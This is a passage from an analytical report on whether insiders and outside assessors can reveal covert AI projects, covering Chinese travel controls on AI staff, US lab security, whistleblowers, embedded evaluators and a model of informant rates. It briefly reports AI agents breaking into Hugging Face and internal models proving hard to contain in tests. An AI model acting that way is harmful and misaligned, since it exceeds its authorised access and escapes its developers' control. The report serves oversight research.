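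The Next Web also says that researchers at other private companies had to surrender their passports. It attributes the wider controls to Bloomberg, but Bloomberg's report describes only a travel approval requirement and mentions held passports only at state-owned companies. The only evidence that private AI companies hold passports is therefore The Information's story about DeepSeek.

### Exit bans on two Manus founders

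Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI company that started in China and moved to Singapore, for $2 billion. Chinese officials investigated the sale because they feared losing technology and talent. The Financial Times reported that they barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving China during the investigation. *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026), an analysis by CISTEC, a Japanese centre for trade security, dates the reports of an exit ban on the chief executive to March 2026.

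China blocked Meta's purchase of Manus in April, and Manus announced in August that it would operate independently again, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026). It is unclear whether the two founders can now travel or what legal grounds officials gave for stopping them.

In the Manus case, unlike DeepSeek's, the state imposed the restriction, and it did so on named people after a particular transaction. Officials were trying to keep the company out of American ownership, and there is no sign that they suspected either founder of informing. But the bans showed other Chinese founders that moving a company to Singapore would not protect them if they were in China when a dispute began.

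### Approval for top AI staff

On 26 May 2026 Bloomberg reported that government agencies had begun to restrict foreign travel by people doing advanced AI work at private companies such as Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, and DeepSeek. Those affected now needed approval from "relevant authorities" before each trip. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) carries the opening of the story and attributes the information to people who asked for anonymity because the subject was sensitive.

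The Edge Singapore's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent*, a reprint of the full story, adds that agencies had informed start-up founders, researchers and executives of the curbs. The authorities chose people by how important they judged them to be to the country, not by seniority or employer alone. A young engineer who can train a large model might therefore need approval to travel while a vice-president of sales does not. If officials choose well, this method restricts the people who would be most useful to a verifier and leaves most of their colleagues free to travel.

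Some private-sector engineers were already reporting their travel plans to the authorities, but did not necessarily need approval. When an engineer only has to report a trip, officials who object must step in to stop it, but the new approval requirement lets them block it by not answering her request.

Bloomberg could not establish how many people the requirement covered, how senior they were or which jobs the government might add. It did not name the agencies that decide on applications. Its sources said the restrictions were not necessarily connected to Manus. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond to requests for comment.

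### The border rules of September 2026

In July 2026 Premier Li Qiang signed State Council Decree No. 841, a regulation of 19 articles on leaving and entering China. The government published it on 31 July, and it took effect on 15 September. Most of it covers subjects unrelated to AI, including warnings about dangerous destinations, false visa applications and the agencies that help people with travel documents.

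Article 4 gives three grounds for barring a Chinese citizen from leaving. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), an English translation, sets them out:

- The police have detained the person for obtaining travel documents by fraud or for crossing the border illegally. Immigration authorities can then impose a ban of six months to three years.
- The person has done something unlawful abroad that endangers national security and interests. A central government department or the person's home province can impose a ban of the same length, starting from the person's return to China.
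- The person has broken rules on export control or on importing and exporting technology, in a way that may endanger the country's industrial or technological security. The commerce ministry or another central department can impose a ban, and the article sets no maximum length.

The third ground is the most obviously relevant to AI. An engineer who explained to a foreign inspector how her company trained a model might be accused of exporting technology without permission, although the regulation does not specify whether such a conversation counts. The second ground could apply to an informant who talks to foreign officials on a trip and then goes home. The advocacy group Human Rights in China points out that this ground depends on a person's conduct abroad, which Chinese embassies and consulates help to verify (HRIC, 2026). A three-year ban would make it hard for a recruited spy to keep meeting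 a handler abroad.

Under Article 3, immigration officials can ask travellers for documents and electronic data when checking their identity and reason for travel. The official purpose is to catch false applications, but an insider carrying files to a verifier would have to consider that an officer might ask to see her phone.

Article 6 requires the authority imposing an exit ban to give the person the facts, reasons, legal basis and means of appeal in writing, unless doing so might affect national security or a criminal investigation. Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, considers this exception the more disturbing provision, because people who do not know about a ban cannot realistically ask a court to review it. Aboluowang's *快逃！中共出境新规藏骇人之处* (2026), which reports his comments, says he advised people to leave while they still could. Gao also thinks Article 4 greatly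 expands the state's power to impose exit bans and confirms long-standing claims about restrictions on leading AI researchers.

Chinese officials say that critics have exaggerated. The National Immigration Administration told the Global Times, a state newspaper, that the regulation would not affect normal tourism, family visits, study or business (*New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won't restrict normal activities*, 2026). In the same article, an unnamed professor at the People's Police University argues that the technology ground applies only if the person has broken a rule and the conduct could endanger security. He says that other countries have comparable powers, citing American and Australian rules on refusing or cancelling passports. The United States revoked Edward Snowden's passport, but only after he had left the country.

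The professor's reading fits the text of Article 4 better than some of the foreign coverage does. CISTEC reads the article more broadly, as a clear legal basis for exit bans wherever national security might be at risk, even if nobody has broken a rule such as an export control. Such bans do not depend on Article 4, because China's exit and entry law, in force since 2013, already lets central government departments stop a citizen whose departure might endanger national security or interests. The 2026 regulation names technology as a reason and sets out the procedure. The professor's two conditions offer limited protection, since the department that wants the ban decides whether they are met and may not have to tell the person.

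The assurance about ordinary travellers is probably accurate, because a tourist without access to sensitive technology is unlikely to fall under any of Article 4's three grounds. Public alarm over the rules had begun by August, weeks before the immigration administration gave this assurance. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), a Globe and Mail article that ChinaTechNews republished, quotes a Beijing resident who began to worry only when his social media filled with warnings about 15 September. In the week before the rules took effect, the Cyberspace Administration, which monitors online discussion, posted that the measures targeted illegal cross-border activity, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026).

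It is unclear how the regulation affects the AI staff in Bloomberg's May report. It lets officials ban people who have broken rules, but these staff need approval to travel because of what they know. Officials imposed that requirement months before the regulation took effect, and Article 4 does not require AI researchers as a group to ask permission before they travel.

### Spouses and children

On 28 September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the government now required the spouses and children of certain executives at AI and chip companies to get permission to leave China, even for short trips. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian summary, says that, according to two of Bloomberg's sources, agencies had told several specialists about the rule for their families. The sources also said that the government planned to add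 more people over time.

The requirement is not a complete ban, and it may not cover the families of everyone who needs approval. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese summary, includes both caveats from Bloomberg and describes the aim as keeping key technology, expertise and sensitive information from reaching the United States.

The family rule makes more sense as a way to ensure that researchers come back than as a way to prevent leaks. A husband who works as a dentist usually has no model designs to disclose, although he could carry a memory card for his wife. A researcher allowed to attend a conference in Vancouver is less likely to stay there if her husband and son are still in Hangzhou, and officials can approve her trip while refusing theirs.

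Heinz Barwich and Ken Alibek, who defected after working on Soviet weapons programs, both made sure close relatives got out too. The Chinese rule would make that harder, because the authorities would learn about the relatives' travel in advance.

### What the state secrets law requires

China's Law on Guarding State Secrets is a much clearer legal basis for travel approval than the border rules. The legislature revised it in February 2024, and the revision took effect that May. Its travel provisions apply to people in posts that involve state secrets. The law divides them into core, important and ordinary personnel according to how secret their work is. Employers must train them to protect secrets and vet them before they take up the post.

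These people need approval from the "relevant departments" to leave the country. The law forbids approval if the authorities believe the trip would endanger national security or seriously damage national interests. It does not name a single national office to make the decision. In government bodies and state companies, the employer typically reviews the request first, and the department that manages the person's appointment then approves it. The law does not make clear who would give that approval for a researcher at a private start-up.

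The limits continue after someone leaves the post. During what the law calls a declassification period, rules restrict former staff from going abroad or taking certain jobs. The law does not fix the length of this period, but official guidance has generally set it at three to five years for core personnel, two to three for important personnel and one to two for ordinary personnel. The duty to protect the secrets continues after the period ends. Americans who leave classified work also remain bound by their nondisclosure agreement, but the agreement does not stop them from travelling.

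The declassification period, like the harmless work that Soviet officials gave German scientists before they went home, lets people leave only once their knowledge is several years old. AI techniques change so quickly that even the two-year period for ordinary employees might remove most of the technical value their knowledge would have for a verifier. Information about a program's existence or location would stay useful for longer.

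It is unclear whether this law covers the people at DeepSeek and Alibaba. The legal definition of state secrets includes science and technology, and private companies can take on classified work for the government. But for the law to apply, officials would normally have to classify the information and designate the posts that handle it. Neither the accounts of DeepSeek's passport rule nor Bloomberg's reports say that officials had done this. The Verge's phrase "trade secrets or even state secrets" suggests that some people close to DeepSeek were also unsure.

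The answer matters a great deal to an engineer who wants to resign. If she holds a designated post, quitting starts a waiting period, and she may have to remain in China for years. If officials have only told her to ask before travelling, the instruction might lapse when she leaves the company. But officials choose people for their importance to the country, so they could keep her on the list.

The reported controls have different sources and different degrees of legal support:

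| Control | Kind of rule | Who decides | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to avoid the United States, 2025 | Unpublished official guidance | Authorities in at least Shanghai, Beijing and Zhejiang | Not reported |
| Passports held at DeepSeek, 2025 | Company practice, possibly on official instructions | High-Flyer, as far as outsiders know | Not reported |
| Approval for AI staff and some relatives, 2026 | Unpublished official instruction | Unnamed government agencies | Not reported |
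| Exit ban for breaking technology rules, 2026 | Published regulation | The commerce ministry or another central department | No maximum in the regulation |
| Approval for people in posts with state secrets | Published law | The "relevant departments" | Throughout the job and for a set period afterwards |

High-Flyer's practice has the weakest apparent legal basis. China's passport law forbids organisations and individuals from unlawfully seizing passports. A private employer would presumably say that its staff handed over their passports voluntarily or that the authorities had asked it to collect them. An employee could in theory demand her passport back, but few people would sue an employer that the government considers strategically important. The Next Web says that companies sometimes present these arrangements as their own policy and sometimes as government guidance, and that the distinction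 is unclear in practice.

### Leaks, arrests and recruitment

The Wall Street Journal's sources gave several reasons for the travel advice, including that experts abroad might reveal confidential information about China's progress in AI. Even loyal researchers could do this, because they talk about their work at conferences and a rival can learn a good deal from hearing which approach failed.

Officials also feared that the United States might have a Chinese executive arrested and use the case in negotiations. Canada had detained Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's finance chief and the daughter of its founder, in December 2018 at the request of the United States, which accused her of fraud. She could not return to China until September 2021. Given that precedent, the advice also protected the people who received it, and an executive might reasonably have avoided Canada even without it.

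Fear of arrest explains the 2025 advice better than it explains the later controls. The advice was about the United States and its allies, where an American arrest request would be most likely to succeed, but Bloomberg's May report describes approval for overseas travel in general. Fear of arrest also does not easily explain why children need permission, or why High-Flyer would hold the passports of researchers few people in Washington had heard of.

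Recruitment is a better explanation for those measures. The Decoder says that officials worried about skilled people moving abroad and about American companies obtaining Chinese technology through acquisitions and licences. The Globe and Mail article also links the travel restrictions to fears that Western companies were poaching top engineers. The Manus sale raised both concerns, because an American company would have acquired a product along with the people who had built it. In *三部门负责人就《国务院关于出境入境管理的规定》答记者问* (刘, 2026), an official interview about the border rules, three government departments said that some citizens had left the country in breach of the rules and then illegally transferred technology abroad, but they gave no examples.

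Migration of AI talent to the United States appears to have already slowed. The Next Web reports that it has fallen by 89 percent since 2017. The figure is not specific to migrants from China, and a small number of departures could still seriously harm a company that depends on a few dozen researchers.

None of the reported explanations involves informants who might expose a breach of an international agreement. But whatever the reason for refusing a trip, the refusal prevents an employee from meeting a verifier abroad as well as from leaving to take a job at Meta.

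The restrictions may also drive away some of the people they are meant to keep. Bloomberg notes that engineers with international ambitions may have to choose between staying in China and leaving earlier in their careers. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) reports that Damien Ma, director of the research centre Carnegie China, told a Singapore newspaper that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent. If the people who most dislike such controls leave before officials put them on a list, those who remain will include fewer potential informants. Those who left could still describe how the companies work, but they would know little about later projects.

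### How common passport custody is in China

Chinese employers outside the AI industry have held passports for much longer. Bloomberg says state-owned companies are known to hold the passports of senior executives and Communist Party officials. Information Age, an Australian technology publication, describes the same practice at state bodies, and Nusca says it also covers academics and other public employees. None of the three gives a figure.

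The practice of holding passports grew out of national rules from 2003 that restricted private travel by middle-ranking and senior officials. Personnel offices keep the passports and return them for approved trips, partly to stop corrupt officials from fleeing abroad. Article 10 of the 2026 border rules, published in Chinese by Xinhua as *受权发布丨国务院关于出境入境管理的规定* (2026), requires travel agents to refuse to help public officials or soldiers improperly obtain foreign nationality or residence, and to report them to the authorities that investigate official misconduct.

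In October 2024 the Financial Times reported that local authorities had, since 2023, extended passport collection to many ordinary public employees, including schoolteachers and rank-and-file staff at universities, local governments and state-owned companies. The newspaper interviewed more than a dozen public-sector workers and found notices from education bureaus in about half a dozen cities. Most schoolteachers have no access to technical secrets, so protecting technology cannot be the main reason for collecting their passports.

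This evidence shows that the practice exists in several places but not what share of teachers it covers. A dozen interviews cannot represent about 19 million full-time teachers, many of whom may never have had a passport. Rules also vary by city, and a notice from an education bureau does not show that every school enforced it. Passport custody seems routine for senior officials and state company executives, but for teachers and junior staff it appears common in some districts and absent or unenforced in others.

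If schools held the passports of even one teacher in a hundred, that would be 190,000 people, more than 500 times the combined staff of DeepSeek and High-Flyer in early 2025. A held passport in China is therefore weak evidence of a covert project, at least in the public sector. Holding passports is more unusual at a private company, where Bloomberg considered even the travel approval requirement a departure from normal practice.

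### What remains unknown

Nobody outside the Chinese government knows how many AI workers need approval to travel. The Next Web refers to "several thousand researchers" as the restrictions spread, but gives no source. Bloomberg's sources mentioned categories of people and named two companies as examples. The number could be a hundred or several thousand, and it may have changed since May, because the government reportedly planned to add more people.

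The travel-approval requirement comes close to an exit ban if officials refuse most requests, but if they approve nearly every conference and holiday, it mainly gives them a record of who went where. Neither Bloomberg report includes an approval rate or names anyone who was refused. Even a low refusal rate would be hard to interpret, since people who expect a refusal may not apply.

It is also unclear whether High-Flyer still holds any passports. DeepSeek's researchers may now need consent to travel from both their employer and the state, or only from the state.

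No Chinese AI worker is publicly known to have been stopped from informing by these controls, but this could have happened without becoming public. A researcher who wanted to speak to a foreign government but could not get to Singapore would have good reason to keep quiet about it, and Article 6 lets officials conceal some exit bans even from the people banned. Similarly, outsiders know of Malyshev, the Soviet technician, only from a KGB report.

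The controls have not silenced everyone. At least five people spoke to The Information about DeepSeek within weeks of the new restrictions, and others described the approval system and the family rule to Bloomberg. These sources did not necessarily have to travel to talk to the press, and they may have been investors, friends or former employees. They disclosed how companies and officials treat staff, which is much less dangerous than disclosing what the staff are building.

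## American AI companies: staff screening, leak investigations and employees who speak out

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI rely on screening, restricted access, monitored computers and confidentiality agreements. An employee who breaks the rules risks dismissal or a lawsuit and, for stealing trade secrets, prison. As far as outsiders know, no American AI company holds its employees' passports or makes them ask permission before a holiday abroad.

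### Controls at the five companies

The companies publish little about how they screen staff. The Financial Times reported in June 2024 that Google and OpenAI had begun to vet employees and recruits more strictly because they feared Chinese spying. In July 2025 it reported that OpenAI required fingerprint scans to enter some rooms, kept some technology on computers without an internet connection, and blocked unapproved outgoing connections. OpenAI had also compartmentalized its research. Staff working on the reasoning model o1, code-named Strawberry, had to check that a colleague belonged to the project's "tent" before discussing it in a shared office. An engineer outside the tent might know that a secret project existed but could tell a verifier almost nothing about it.

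Anthropic announced in May 2025 that two people must approve access to its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. A leading model's weights are very large, so slowing the transfer gives security staff time to notice a theft.

Google's monitoring did not detect Linwei Ding's theft of its trade secrets for about a year. According to his indictment, he copied text from confidential files into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. A colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google office to make him appear to be at work while he was in China.

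Google DeepMind also controls what researchers publish and how soon they can join a rival. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company held back strategically important papers for six months. Business Insider reported that some British staff had contracts barring them from working for a competitor for up to a year.

Meta dismissed about 20 employees in February 2025 for sharing confidential information. A spokesperson told The Verge that leaking broke company policy "no matter the intent", so the policy also covers employees who leak to expose a danger, although the law protects some disclosures. Business Insider reported that xAI managers told the people who train its chatbot to install software on their own computers to track the websites and applications they used during working hours. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, accusing him of copying confidential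 files before he left for OpenAI.

Most of these reports are more than a year old, and the companies may have tightened their rules since.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and what replaced them

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made the promise. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him about 85 percent of his family's wealth. Vox published the terms, and within a week OpenAI said it would not take anyone's shares and released most former employees from the promise.

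OpenAI removed the clause from its standard exit papers. It later published a policy on raising concerns, which offers staff an anonymous hotline and confirms their right to report to regulators. Anthropic promised in its October 2024 safety policy not to use such clauses to discourage people from raising safety concerns in public.

Ordinary confidentiality duties still apply at both companies, so the change helped people who want to criticize their former employer more than those who want to reveal secret work. A former employee can now call OpenAI reckless on television, for example, but may still be sued for describing an unreleased model.

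### Three dismissed safety researchers

OpenAI has twice dismissed staff in disputes over what they shared with outside researchers. In April 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later said he had shown three outsiders a document on safety and security after removing what he considered sensitive. OpenAI regarded this as a leak.

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reported that the three had helped investigate how OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

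In an open letter on 8 October, the researchers denied mishandling sensitive information and wrote that OpenAI's statements about them had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that they also accused OpenAI of putting corporate interests before safety. OpenAI replied that the researchers had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that it had not fired them for raising concerns. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged “breach of trust”* also covers the dispute.

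Outsiders cannot judge who is right without knowing what the three shared. The dismissals could frighten their colleagues either way. If the company keeps its evidence secret, a safety researcher who regularly talks to outside groups cannot tell which conversation would get her fired, so the safest choice is to have fewer.

### The case for stricter controls

Many security specialists think the companies protect their work too weakly. A 2024 RAND report on model weights, led by Sella Nevo, listed 38 ways to steal them and used a five-level security scale like the one in RAND's later report on algorithmic insights. In AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), Nevo explains that a strategically vital project would need the fifth level to withstand a country like China. Such an attacker may employ more than 1,000 people and spend years on one operation, trying to recruit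 the project's staff while hacking its computers.

The same article describes security measures that a government-led project might copy from classified sites. Guards would control the entrances, and staff would leave their phones outside. The servers would have no connection to the outside world, and few people could enter more than one laboratory. Applicants would face checks like those for a security clearance, sometimes including a polygraph. Anne Neuberger, who was the NSA's chief risk officer after Edward Snowden's leaks, recommends "extensive monitoring for anomalous activity" by staff who have already passed these checks.

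Aschenbrenner went further in *Situational Awareness*, an essay he published two months after OpenAI fired him. He expected a government project to need strict vetting, clearances, constant monitoring and limits on employees' freedom to leave. In November 2024 a congressional commission on China called for a program like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all intellectual tasks.

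Staffing such a program would be difficult. AI Frontiers cites a count in which nearly half of top AI researchers originally came from China, and investigators might be unable to complete checks on many of them. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, predicts that if the government sends engineers to rural North Dakota, they will join a start-up instead. Nevo replies that the fifth level would cover only the small groups that work directly with the weights of the most advanced models, and that most staff do not need such access.

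### Why protection against theft also prevents disclosure

Personnel security specialists tend to treat leakers and spies as one problem. Martin and Mercer define an insider as someone who betrays an employer's trust in potentially harmful ways, and they list leaking alongside espionage, sabotage and fraud. They count damage to reputation and trouble with regulators among the harms. By that standard, an engineer who tells a regulator about a dangerous experiment could count as a security failure, even if the public benefits.

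An engineer can expose a secret training run without taking the model, so a rule that two people must approve access to the weights, or a limit on large transfers, does not stop her from describing the run. Controls on information and conversation are a bigger obstacle to disclosure, because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of a violation. For example, the number of chips in a training run would help a competitor plan its own run and help a verifier detect a breach.

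Nevo's proposal to isolate only small groups would spare most employees these restrictions, but the isolated employees would have the most to disclose. If a company restricted 40 people with access to an unreleased model, thousands of others could remain free to speak, but a verifier might still learn nothing about the model.

One response is to build protected reporting routes into the secure program. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes a dissent channel for technical staff and contractors. It would have to resolve each concern, whereas some existing government channels only pass concerns on. She models it on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's process, in which a three-person panel, ideally from outside the dissenter's chain of command, examines the technical question. A surrogate could argue the case to keep the dissenter anonymous, and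 the dissenter could appeal.

Hastings-Woodhouse would also let junior technical staff halt a training run immediately, though longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior staff. She acknowledges that a saboteur could misuse this power. A more cautious version would let staff request a pause and require auditors or risk specialists to consider the request quickly.

These routes would suit an engineer who thinks her managers have overlooked a danger. They would be less useful to one who discovers that the program's leaders are deliberately breaking an international agreement, because the proposal sends reports to those leaders as well as to internal auditors. Anonymity also offers little protection when only a dozen people could have known what the report contains. Leo Szilard's 1945 petition also went through official channels and apparently did not reach President Truman in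 time.

### What employees said in autumn 2026

American companies have not isolated their staff to this degree, and several employees spoke publicly in the autumn of 2026. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that AI could cause human extinction. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that he thought neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. According to Digital Market Reports, he called the company's culture "broken", and OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

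These warnings were mainly opinions. They deserve attention because both men had worked where they could see unpublished evidence, and Robinson's job involved deciding how to describe risks to the public. But a verifier can't check whether a company's culture is broken. Someone who had read only published research could also conclude that AI might cause extinction, so that warning alone doesn't indicate that Anthropic was hiding anything.

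Axios published a more revealing account on 24 November, reporting that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. That is also an opinion, and the employees disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. But Axios also reported that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff had found these models hard to contain or control in internal tests. Someone with access to the test records could confirm or refute these claims about hidden work.

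The disclosure still left out details a verifier would want, such as when each company trained its model, on how many chips and in which building. Companies normally have a stronger model in testing than on sale, so the trouble in the tests is more informative than the models' existence. Weak controls thus let the public learn that insiders were alarmed, but it learned much less about the systems that alarmed them.

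### Assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Meanwhile, the companies have begun to give selected outsiders access. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge on 12 September. Both pledges followed public alarm about the attack on Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the usual test of a finished model could not have caught that incident, which arose much earlier in development.

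Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started working with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops and desks at the company, and Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks.

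OpenAI followed on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, set out its plans in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The three sets of terms below differ most on contact with staff and publication.

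| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff on site for six weeks from early December |
| Access | Internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk teams have them | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, and selected tests |
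| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | OpenAI approves staff in advance; Apollo must involve it before a substantive talk with anyone else | Not described |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports; claims from staff need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | No results about internal-only models |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

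All three organisations may tell readers when redactions affected their conclusions. Transluce will also list what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, and will give an unredacted report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Each Transluce employee needs OpenAI's approval to work on site, and OpenAI can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest.

Critics say that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen these relationships, that assessors can ask to speak to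 more staff, and that the industry has no standards for such work yet. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of organisations but agrees that the terms fall short of the pledge. He thinks Goodfire's role resembles a contractor's because its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

### METR's first findings

METR had been studying Anthropic for two months when the company announced the new arrangement. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people held around fifteen interviews and examined Anthropic's internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR took no payment, but that Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

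In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The team writes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from this assessment, not just the narrow categories it announced in October. Anthropic said it was removing confidential details that could speed up other developers.

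METR still told the public things that Anthropic had not. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

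An employee who leaked those figures could have lost her job, and a reporter might not have known whether to believe her. METR could publish them under its own name after examining the underlying records. Its report was more specific than the accounts of Coxon's and Robinson's departures.

### Whether assessors can replace informants

Outside assessors can do part of an informant's work if a company acknowledges a program and lets them examine it. They understand the technical evidence and can correct a public account that is too reassuring. They also give an employee someone on site to talk to, so she doesn't need a foreign trip or a secret meeting.

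That last advantage depends on the terms. An Anthropic employee can approach METR as she would a colleague, although company laptops could presumably record the contact. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who is not on the approved list, which could expose her. Apollo also cannot publish her account without OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof. This rule protects OpenAI from false rumours, but a genuine informant often has no other evidence. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something, which would at least warn readers that the matter was unresolved.

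Other critics doubt that company-approved assessors can be independent enough. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at will. Cotra (2026) makes a separate argument in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that the science of AI risk is too immature for the public to rely on an evaluator's private judgment and that researchers therefore need to see the evidence and debate it. Readers of METR's redacted assessment, for example, must trust conclusions they cannot check.

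A covert project would be harder for assessors to detect. Company leaders could keep it on separate computers, staff it with people the assessors never meet, and refuse any request that might expose it. An informant can reveal such a project because she does not need the company's consent to see it. Assessors would have to infer it from gaps in what they can see, such as chips that no declared project uses or researchers whose work nobody will describe. METR's data on training compute and staff numbers at Anthropic might reveal such gaps if the company's figures were complete. Transluce's list of refused requests at OpenAI could also help a verifier decide what to ask about next.

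## How much the silence of staff proves

An informant can reveal a covert project that outside assessors never see, but usually nobody comes forward. A verifier then has to decide whether there is nothing to report or the people who know are unable or unwilling to speak. Silence about the Soviet centrifuge plants, for example, helped mislead American analysts in 1964.

How far silence should lower a verifier's suspicion depends on how many people know enough to expose a project, how likely each is to do so in a given year, and how long the project has run.

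### Informants per person-year

We can estimate a rough yearly rate from the historical cases by dividing the number of known informants by the number of people who understood the program times the number of years in which they could have informed. For the two Soviet programs, the calculation below uses 3,000 and 5,000 people, based on estimates of "a few thousand" and "several thousand". It counts the Soviet nuclear program up to 1958, when the last of its three known defectors came over.

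| | Manhattan Project | Soviet nuclear program | Biopreparat |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with real knowledge | About 1,000 | Perhaps 3,000 | Perhaps 5,000 |
| Duration in secret | About 3 years | About 6.5 years, to September 1949 | About 17 years, to 1992 |
| Known informants | At least 6 | At least 3 by 1958 | At least 2 |
| First outside knowledge | Autumn 1941 for British work; by February 1943 from inside the American project | 1945 | Suspicion from 1979; October 1989 from an insider |
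| Person-years | 3,000 | 45,000, counting to 1958 | 85,000 |
| Informants per person-year | 0.002 | 0.00007 | 0.00002 |

On these figures, someone who understood the Manhattan Project was about 30 times as likely to inform in a given year as someone who understood the Soviet bomb program, and about 85 times as likely as an insider at Biopreparat. Soviet insiders probably informed less often, but the size of the gap is very uncertain. Counting 30 of the German specialists who talked after they went home would raise the Soviet nuclear rate to about 0.0007, a third of the American rate. One more defector from Biopreparat would raise its rate by half.

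The rates also measure different behaviour. The six informants in the Manhattan Project were spies who stayed in their jobs and reported to a government that already had couriers in American cities, whereas Pasechnik and Alibek had to leave their country and their careers. Nobody in the Manhattan Project is known to have gone to the public or a neutral body, so the American rate for that kind of informant is zero.

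The counts of informants for all three programs leave out those who are still undiscovered. Historians identified Oscar Seborer, the Los Alamos technician, only in 2019, and Western intelligence services may still be protecting the names of some Soviet sources. The counts also leave out people who tried and failed, like the technician Malyshev.

The controls were also not the only reason for the low Soviet rates. Fear and loyalty kept people quiet too, and no program had one of these three influences without the others.

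The rate is far lower among Americans with security clearances. Herbig counted about three offenders a year among some four million clearance holders, which is less than one per million person-years. But most clearance holders know of nothing that a treaty forbids, so few of them have the engineer's reason to speak. Chinese and American AI companies can't be added to the comparison, because nobody has shown that any of them is running a covert project.

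### The chance that nobody speaks

Suppose that n people know enough to expose a project that has run for T years, and that each has a chance r of informing successfully each year. The expected number of successful informants is n × r × T. If people act independently and informing is rare, the chance that nobody informs successfully is e^(−nrT), where e is about 2.718.

If 300 people know about a project and each has a 0.002 chance per year of informing, the expected number of informants over two years is 1.2, and the chance that no one informs is 0.30.

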